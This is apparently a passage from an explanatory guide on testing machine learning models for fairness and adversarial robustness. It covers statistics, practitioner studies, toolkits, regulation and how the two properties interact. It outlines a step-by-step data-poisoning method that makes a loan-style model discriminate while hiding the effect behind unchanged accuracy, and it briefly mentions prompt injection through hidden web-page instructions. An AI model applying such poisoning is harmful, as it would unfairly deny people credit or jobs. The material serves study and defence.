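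Mistakes about group membership can also distort the measured gap. If the bank puts a random 10% of each group's creditworthy applicants in the wrong group, the measured gap falls to about 12 points, because each recorded group contains some people from the other. A bank that guesses ethnicity from surnames or postcodes will therefore tend to underestimate the gap, unless its mistakes are related to the model's decisions.

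This difference affects how a tester may combine results. A tester can run many attacks on each input and keep the worst result, because each successful attack proves a failure. Doing the same with fairness comparisons is riskier, because some may raise false alarms. If a model treats all groups equally and a tester makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. AIF360 offered more than 70 bias metrics when Deng and colleagues studied it, so a tester could quickly reach 20 comparisons. Choosing the metric with the smallest gap would be even worse.

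### When a result goes out of date

A model's robustness score can fall even if the model hasn't changed. For example, AutoAttack reduced one adversarially trained network's score from 47% to 44.04%.

A fairness result can improve or worsen when the population changes. Suppose the loan model approves 90% of creditworthy employees and 50% of creditworthy self-employed people in both groups. The 15-point gap then appears if 15 of the 40 creditworthy applicants in group B are self-employed and nobody in group A is. If only four of the 40 are self-employed the next year, the same model produces a gap of 4 points. The bank would be wrong to conclude that it had fixed anything, because the model still treats self-employed applicants the same way.

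### Sampling error

Both tests use a sample of inputs or people, and another sample would give a somewhat different result. For a share *p* measured on *n* independent cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

> 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A robust accuracy of 60% on 1,000 inputs has a margin of error of 3.0 points, giving an interval of 57% to 63%. This interval applies only to the attacks the tester ran, so a better attack could still bring the score well below 57%.

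The RobustBench example uses only 50 images, so its margin of error is about 14 points. The difference between its 52% and the same network's 59.53% on the full test set is within that margin.

A gap between two groups contains the sampling error of both rates:

> 1.96 × √(*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) / *n*_A + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B) / *n*_B)

In the loan example, the rate is 0.90 for 60 people in group A and 0.75 for 40 people in group B, a gap of 15 points with a margin of error of 15.4 points. The interval runs from 0.4 points in favour of group B to 30.4 points in favour of group A, so by this calculation the gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

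The result is very close to the threshold for significance. Another standard test, which calculates the error by assuming the same approval rate for both groups, gives a probability of about 4.5% for a gap at least this large if the true rates are equal, which would count as significant at the usual 5% threshold. Neither result establishes fairness, because the data are also consistent with a gap of 30 points, so the bank needs more data.

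With ten times as many applicants in each group, the margin would fall to 4.9 points. But the size of the smaller group matters most. If 950 of 1,000 creditworthy applicants were from group A and 50 were from group B, the margin would still be 12 points. Metrics based on true outcomes make this problem worse because they use only part of each group. In the loan example, only 100 of the 200 people count towards the true positive rates.

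### Security testing in industry

Studies of practitioners suggest that many organisations never get as far as interpreting a robustness score. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Of the 25 organisations that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 said they did not have the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives 25 of 28, which may count the three that gave no satisfactory answer.)

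Organisations lacked knowledge and staff more than software, since CleverHans, Foolbox and ART already existed. Only five organisations said they had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. Because large companies had released TensorFlow and PyTorch, many security analysts assumed that models built with them were already secure against adversarial attacks.

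The organisations also worried about different attacks from those most common in toolkits. Ten said poisoning would affect them most, six said model theft, and only two said adversarial examples. (The answers add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one.) A company that runs a standard evasion test may therefore learn little about the attack that worries it most.

Those answers reflect what respondents worried about, and famous incidents can influence that. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked high partly because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post offensive messages. Their sample also included many security companies and no startups.

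Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why companies leave models undefended. Almost none of them had tested a model with attacks before release or considered doing so, and none reported monitoring a model for attacks afterwards. Mink and colleagues found three groups of obstacles:

- employers gave staff little reason to learn about these attacks, and most of the teaching material consisted of research papers;
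- staff could not assess the risk to their own systems, and some misunderstood the attacks;
- companies had not made clear who was responsible for defending models, and machine learning and security teams rarely talked to each other.

Some of these people may have had good reason to skip the test. Several worked on sales or financial forecasts from internal data, which an outsider might have little opportunity or reason to manipulate. Skipping it is much harder to excuse for the others, who worked in banking, defence or telecommunications. Mink and colleagues recruited participants through a freelancing site and set out to identify obstacles, so their interviews can't show how common each obstacle is.

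Newer evidence is limited. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and concluded that a background in security, but not in machine learning, is associated with concern about these attacks. The *p*-values were 0.017 and 0.035 for the two measures of security background, and 0.056 and 0.101 for the two measures of machine learning background. A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if none exists.

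The p-values of 0.035 and 0.056 are far too close to show that one background matters and the other doesn't, especially with 12 people. Kakkad and colleagues also ran six such tests, and dividing the 5% threshold by six to allow for this leaves only one significant result, which concerns privacy. Their conclusion is plausible and agrees with the interviews by Mink and colleagues, but the survey adds little support for it.

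### How people choose a fairness measure

Fairness toolkits are easier to run than robustness toolkits, so it is easier to get a number from them without thinking about what it measures. Deng and colleagues watched 11 practitioners use fairness toolkits. Most copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to reason about what the choice of metric or protected attribute would imply.

Seven participants had first planned to predict a number, such as a student's grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category once they saw that AIF360 and Fairlearn supported this better. The switch can change the fairness result. If a model underestimates one group's grades by two points, predicting who needs tutoring may show a large gap between groups when many students are close to the cutoff, and no gap when most are far from it.

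Seven participants also tried to make the model fair by removing attributes such as sex before training. This doesn't work reliably because other columns can carry the same information, and none of the seven checked for such columns. If the bank deletes the attribute altogether, it can no longer measure the gap. It can instead leave the attribute out of the model and keep it for testing.

In a separate survey by Deng and colleagues, five of 31 respondents said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, 15 said it had none, and 11 weren't sure. Of 24 people who answered another question, 14 said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem, and 22 said stakeholder demand was important in deciding whether to test. The 11 people interviewed had never used a fairness toolkit before, so experienced users may do better.

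Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, found similar problems in 26 interviews covering 23 countries. Teams checked fairness inconsistently and often ranked it below model performance, deadlines and missing features. Many of the difficulties began with the requirement itself. For example, one requirement from the literature is that a loan system should treat applicants fairly whatever their financial background. A developer can't test that without a metric, and a lender has to give some weight to applicants' finances.

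Even researchers can confuse fairness terms. Boufaied and colleagues describe demographic parity and statistical parity as two criteria that are hard to satisfy together, although these are normally two names for the same criterion.

A robustness requirement can be just as vague, for instance if it is only that a model must "resist attacks", but the standard way to complete it is to specify a threat model. Completing a fairness requirement means deciding which inequality matters, which is harder to leave to a developer. Neither set of studies can show which kind of testing companies neglect more, because Deng and colleagues recruited people who had already dealt with fairness problems at work, while Mink and colleagues recruited people who build models of any kind.

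### Are fairness toolkits better maintained?

At first sight, fairness software is in better health than robustness software:

| Status | Fairness projects | Robustness projects |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 32.2% | 17.9% |
| Inactive | 62.7% | 78.6% |
| Archived | 5.1% | 3.6% |

The fairness figures come from Mim and colleagues and the robustness figures from Owotogbe and colleagues, but the two teams identified active projects differently. Owotogbe and colleagues applied their fixed 180-day rule. Mim and colleagues defined "active" in a similar way but assigned the labels with a statistical classifier, which they trained on 1,003 other repositories using features such as the number of contributors and closed issues. The classifier could therefore label a project "inactive" despite a recent change, or "active" without one.

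The size of the fairness sample is also unclear. Mim and colleagues mention 50, 61 and 62 projects in different places, but their percentages fit 59. Even if both teams had used the same rule on random samples of 59 and 28 projects, the 14-point difference would have a margin of error of about 18 points.

Fairness and robustness projects seem to last about equally long. Mim and colleagues found that 53% of fairness projects become inactive within three years, measuring each project from its first change to its last. The median lifespan of 40.63 months for robustness projects looks longer, but it includes another 180 days without changes. A second set of estimates from Owotogbe and colleagues, which apparently leaves out those 180 days, shows 53.2% of robustness projects inactive after three years.

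Robustness and fairness tools differ more clearly in who makes them. Companies produced 43% of the fairness projects but only 18% of the robustness projects, most of which came from universities. Mim and colleagues found that projects from companies and other organisations outside universities were maintained most consistently. ART and AIF360 both began at IBM, but only ART fits this pattern.

### What laws and standards require

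The EU's AI Act covers both robustness and fairness. It treats AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the bank's loan model would probably fall under its strictest rules. Article 10 requires developers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. The Act also permits developers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. This partly solves the bank's problem of being unable to measure a gap between groups because it has no record of who belongs to which group.

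Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The threats that developers must address where appropriate include data poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The article also mentions bias in systems that keep learning after release. If such a system refuses one group too often, its refusals could become training data and reinforce the error.

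Neither article specifies a metric, a perturbation budget or a maximum permitted gap. Technical standards are supposed to supply much of this detail, and delays in writing them were a main reason for postponing the rules. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys, the date is now 2 August 2028.

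New York City's Local Law 144 allows employers in the city to use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest rate in the same comparison. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of people in each group who score above the median instead of the selection rate. The employer must publish the results.

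This audit needs only records of who applied and what the tool decided, not true outcomes or access to the model. It can't show whether the tool rejects good candidates more often in one group, because the data doesn't identify the good candidates. The law also sets no minimum ratio. If a hiring tool had the same selection rates as the loan model, 62% and 42%, the employer could publish the ratio of 0.68 and still comply with Local Law 144, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

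The best-known pass mark is the US four-fifths rule, which four federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978. Their guidelines generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. However, a smaller difference can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on few people. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.68 runs from about 0.51 to 0.89. The tester can be fairly confident that the selection rates differ, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8.

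The federal government now gives the rule less weight. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which is when a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Workers and job applicants can still sue employers over disparate impact, because an executive order can't repeal the Civil Rights Act. A ratio below 0.8 is still a useful warning for employers, although a higher ratio doesn't prove that a practice is legal.

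Nothing similar exists for adversarial attacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a revised, voluntary taxonomy of attacks in March 2025. For models that classify or predict, NIST divides attacks into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and counts model extraction, which ART treats separately, as a privacy attack. For generative models, the taxonomy adds attacks through prompts, including instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document the model reads. Testers can use these terms to say exactly which attacks a test covered, but the taxonomy doesn't set a robust accuracy that a model must reach.

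A universal robustness figure would make little sense. A robust accuracy of 70% at a perturbation budget of 8/255 may be an excellent result for an image classifier, but it doesn't measure how well a loan model handles applicants who lie about their income. Tests of language models are even less standardized. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws. Without agreed criteria, two teams can test the same model and reach opposite verdicts, and a company can choose a test it expects to pass.

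### Both tests in one toolkit

AI Verify, an open-source toolkit started by Singapore's government, tests models for both fairness and robustness. Its original version handles classification and regression models that use tabular or image data. For tabular data, the robustness test uses the Boundary Attack to alter records, then compares the model's accuracy on the original and altered records. For images, AI Verify also applies ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise.

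If the bank tested its loan model this way, it would have to supply the following:

| Input | Fairness test | Robustness test |
|---|---|---|
| A working model | To get one prediction per applicant | To get predictions for many altered copies |
| Test applications | Yes | Yes |
| True outcomes | Yes | Yes |
| Each applicant's group | Yes | No |
| A decision about which errors matter most | Yes | No |

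To help with the last of these, AI Verify asks the user a series of questions, including whether false positives or false negatives are the greater concern, and suggests a fairness metric based on the answers. If the bank is most concerned about refusing creditworthy people, its answers would lead it towards true positive rates.

The robustness test requires less input from the user, which is a weakness for tabular data. Unless the bank adds limits on what applicants can change, impossible applications will count as successful attacks and the model may look weaker than it is. Relying on a single slow attack can make it look stronger than it is. AI Verify doesn't set a pass mark for either test, so the bank has to decide how large a gap between groups and how much loss of accuracy under attack it will accept.

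## How robustness and fairness affect each other

A robustness score averages over all the test data, so it can hide a large difference between groups. The loan model's clean accuracy is 86% for group A and 78% for group B. Suppose under attack the model is still right about 70 of the 100 applicants in group A and 50 of the 100 in group B. Its overall robust accuracy is then 60%, but the gap between the groups has grown from 8 percentage points to 20.

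The gap grew because the attack succeeded more often in group B. It succeeded on 28 of the 78 group B applicants whom the model had originally classified correctly (36%), compared with 16 of 86 in group A (19%). If it had succeeded equally often in both groups, the gap would have shrunk to about 6 points, so group B's lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the growth.

To calculate robust accuracy by group, a tester can run ART's altered inputs through the model and pass the predictions to Fairlearn's `MetricFrame`. An applicant should count as correct only if the model is right both before and after the attack. By default, ART tries to change the model's prediction, so it may turn a wrong decision into a right one. If it did so for all 14 wrong decisions in group A and all 22 in group B, counting only the predictions made after the attack would give accuracies of 84% and 72%, a gap of only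 12 points.

Each group's measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy, but the measured gap between two groups can be larger or smaller than the true gap. A stronger attack might reduce group A's accuracy to 52% and group B's only to 48%, leaving a gap of 4 points.

### Distance to the decision boundary

An applicant withstands an attack if their distance from the model's decision boundary, called the minimal perturbation, is larger than the attack's budget. Clean accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary people are on, so two groups can have the same clean accuracy and very different robustness. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example in which a classifier is right about everyone, but an attack with a fixed budget succeeds on 70% of one group and 30% of the other. With a different boundary through the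 same data, the classifier is still right about everyone, but the attack succeeds on 30% of each group.

They define robustness bias at a budget τ using only the people the model classifies correctly. For two groups, it is

> |P(distance > τ | correct, group A) − P(distance > τ | correct, group B)|

In the loan example, this is 81% − 64%, or 17 points.

Nanda and colleagues looked for this bias in networks that predict a person's age group from a photograph. They estimated each photograph's distance from the boundary with DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack and randomized smoothing. On UTKFace, a face dataset labeled by race, gender and age, the networks were generally less robust for black people and more robust for Asian people. On Adience, another face dataset, robustness hardly differed by gender.

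This is reasonable evidence that unequal robustness exists, but it gives little indication of the size of the effect. Nanda and colleagues mostly report its direction and plot the distances, without giving a robust accuracy for each race. Age may explain part of the racial difference, since the networks were also less robust for people aged 40 to 60 than for children under 15. The estimated direction can also be wrong. For logistic regression, where exact distances are available, the attacks correctly identified whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 of 151 cases, and randomized smoothing did so in 101.

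### Adversarial training and object classes

Nanda and colleagues audited networks with ordinary training. Adversarial training makes a network more robust on average, but some classes benefit much more than others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 both ways and attacked it with PGD at a budget of 8/255:

| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
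|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |

The average robust accuracy over all ten classes was 43.6%, which isn't close to the figure for either cars or cats. CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images in every class, so a shortage of cat images can't explain the difference between the two.

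The ordinary network's robust accuracy was equal across classes only because it was zero in every one. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy even for cats. The loss was in clean accuracy, which fell by 23.5 points for cats and 4.3 for cars.

Xu and colleagues explain the widening gap with a model of two classes, an easy one and a more spread-out hard one. In a version with one input feature, suppose the easy class has an average of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the hard class has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and the classifier separates them with one threshold. The threshold with the fewest errors on clean data is −0.34. If an attacker can move every input by 1, the threshold with the fewest errors is 0.24, which is closer to the hard class.

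| Error rate | Easy class | Hard class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold, no attack | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Ordinary threshold, under attack | 25.5% | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Robust threshold, no attack | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% |
| Robust threshold, under attack | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |

The attack pushes many members of the tightly packed easy class across the ordinary threshold. Moving the threshold corrects most of these errors and adds fewer errors in the hard class, whose members are more thinly spread. The average error under attack falls by about two points, but the two classes' error rates, which were nearly equal, become 11% for the easy class and 35% for the hard class.

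Xu and colleagues prove that the threshold always shifts this way for linear classifiers on such data. Their proof also implies that the easy class's clean accuracy should improve, but for cars it didn't. The model therefore explains the growing gap but not the general loss of clean accuracy.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found gaps between classes across several image collections and network architectures in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*. On CIFAR-10, different architectures struggled with mostly the same classes, and changing the optimiser or learning-rate schedule made little difference. This suggests that the gaps come mostly from the images. For example, the networks often confused cats and dogs, which look alike.

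To narrow the gap between classes, Benz and colleagues adjusted the class weights after each pass through the training data, raising the weight of every class with below-average accuracy by 0.05 and lowering the others by the same amount. In adversarial training, this reduced the shortfall in robust accuracy for cats, the worst class, from over 30 points to about 15. But accuracy on cats rose by only about 7 points, while overall robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, so more than half of the reduction came from lower accuracy on other classes.

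Later methods are more selective. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several that adjust the strength of the training attack for each class, and one that trades robustness between similar classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports significant gains for cats and deer on CIFAR-10, with slight losses for some of the stronger classes. It also reports the lowest variance between classes of the methods it compares, including under AutoAttack. Variance should not be the only measure, because a network that fails equally on every class has a variance of zero.

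*FERD* (2025) calls large class gaps an inevitable result of making a model more robust. The repairs suggest that the gaps need not be large, even if they are inevitable. *GF-Score* (2026) offers a way to measure the gaps in a finished model without retraining or attacking it.

### Groups of people

Cats and cars are classes, the answers the model chooses between. In the loan example, the classes are "would repay" and "would not repay", and each contains people from both groups. The model correctly classifies 84% of the people who would repay and 80% of those who would not, so its accuracy is nearly equal across classes. Yet it approves 90% of the creditworthy people in group A and only 75% in group B. Xu and colleagues suggest that a robust face recognition system might protect ethnic communities unequally, but results for cats and cars can't establish that.

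Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested groups of people directly. They trained models on 45,222 census records to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, without giving the models the person's sex. The attack could change six numeric columns, such as age and working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each. These are the results for a small neural network, averaged over three runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for high and low earners, and the gaps are the men's rate minus the women's, in percentage points:

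| Training | Balanced accuracy, clean → attacked | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% → 62.8% | 18.6 → 24.2 | 8.0 → 6.4 |
| Adversarial | 77.5% → 74.2% | 18.3 → 18.9 | 8.7 → 9.9 |
| Adversarial, with a parity limit | 74.3% → 71.1% | 10.0 → 9.6 | −8.7 → −9.8 |

The attack widened the gap in positive predictions by 5.6 points, although it was designed only to cause errors. Adversarial training prevented most of that growth but left the original gap almost unchanged. It may even have made logistic regression less fair. The gap in true positive rates on clean data rose from 12 points to 17, but the runs varied by four or five points, so that increase is uncertain.

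The parity limit penalises the model if men's and women's average predicted probabilities differ by more than about 12 points. It roughly halved the gap in positive predictions, mostly by giving men fewer of them. The true positive rate, which is the share of high earners correctly identified, fell 11 points for men and rose 6 for women. This reversed the gap in true positive rates, which a check of demographic parity alone would have missed.

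The robustness figures may be too high because the final test used only ten steps of PGD from one random start. The training attack was even weaker, as its ten steps of 0.01 could move a value by only 0.1. The attack could also produce impossible records, for instance by changing someone's years of education but not their qualification. The findings come from one dataset and one attribute, so they show that adversarial training can leave a fairness gap in place, but not that it usually does.

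### Attacks on fairness itself

An attacker may want to make a model unfair without making it less accurate. Suppose someone tampers with the loan model's training data, and the retrained model makes these decisions:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 58 of 60 | 22 of 40 |
| Would not repay, approved | 12 of 40 | 4 of 60 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 78% |
| Approval rate | 70% | 26% |

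The disparate impact ratio has fallen from 0.68 to 0.37, and the gap in true positive rates has grown from 15 to 42 percentage points. Accuracy is unchanged in both groups, so even measuring it separately for each group would not reveal the problem.

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, developed a way to search for training records that have this kind of effect:

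1. Copy a real record and reverse its label.
2. Add it to the training data and retrain the model.
3. On separate records, measure how far the model favours the privileged group.
4. Use the gradient to change the added record's features so that this bias grows, keeping each feature within its normal range.
5. Repeat until the bias stops growing.

In step 3, the attacker pretends that the correct outcome is favourable for every unprivileged person and unfavourable for every privileged person, then maximises the model's loss on those labels. This pushes the model towards deciding against unprivileged people and in favour of privileged people.

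Solans and colleagues tested the attack on artificial data and on the records of 6,167 offenders from the COMPAS dispute. It increased the differences between groups and affected accuracy less. An ordinary poisoning attack, which aims to reduce accuracy, affected fairness much less. Their attack also worked without access to the target model, using a substitute trained on similar data, but once the poisoned records exceeded about 20%, accuracy sometimes fell enough to reveal the attack. Attacks designed on logistic regression transferred well to support vector machines and less well to decision trees and random forests.

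Other researchers have extended the idea. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) adds two attacks, one of which lets the attacker choose how much accuracy to sacrifice for more unfairness. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) presents a framework for attacking accuracy and fairness together.

A fairness evaluation can detect the damage if its test data comes from a source the attacker couldn't alter, but it can't identify the cause, because biased historical records could produce the same gap.

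### Searching for unequal treatment

Individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people, is where the two kinds of testing come closest. Employers' hiring practices have long faced a manual version of this test, in which researchers send out identical CVs under names typical of different ethnic groups. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, automated it with a search much like PGD. Starting from a real person's record *x*, the search looks for a comparable record *x′* on which the model does badly:

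> maximise *L*(*x′*, *y*) − λ × *d*(*x*, *x′*)²

The distance *d* ignores differences that shouldn't matter, such as a person's name or sex, and penalises the rest. The search adjusts λ to keep the average squared distance within a budget.

This distance makes the search very different from a robustness test. Suppose a loan model approves applicants when 2 × income − debt + 0.3 × postcode − 0.5 is positive, where postcode is 1 for one side of town and 0 for the other. Two applicants, Kim and Lee, should both be refused, and the model refuses both. The robustness test allows income and debt to change by up to 0.03 each, and the fairness test allows a change of postcode:

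| | Income | Debt | Postcode | Score | After the robustness attack | After changing the postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.06 | 0.15 |
| Lee | 0.375 | 0.60 | 1 | −0.05 | 0.04 | −0.35 |

The model withstands the attack on Kim's application but would have approved Kim at another address, a failure that the robustness test would miss. It treats Lee the same at either address but would approve Lee for a loan after a small lie about income and debt, which the fairness test would miss.

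Yurochkin and colleagues found the same difference in training. They built a classifier that labels words as positive or negative, then gave it people's names. Its scores for names typical of white Americans were 7.01 higher on average than for names typical of African Americans. Robust training with straight-line distance reduced the gap to 3.88. Training with a distance that ignored differences between names reduced the gap to 0.30, and accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%.

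On census data, they changed each person's recorded sex and race and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. The prediction stayed the same for 86.5% of people with ordinary training and 98.4% with their method, although balanced accuracy fell from 82.9% to 78.9%. Adversarial debiasing, which AIF360 and Fairlearn also offer, more than halved the gap between men's and women's true positive rates. But only 84.1% of its predictions stayed the same when sex and race were changed, which is lower than with ordinary training.

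As with any attack, failing to find an unfair pair doesn't prove that none exists. A pair that is found is also easier to dispute than most adversarial images. Anyone can see that a slightly altered image of a panda still shows a panda, but the bank may argue that postcode is a legitimate sign of risk. Yurochkin and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks have no agreed measure of which people are comparable.
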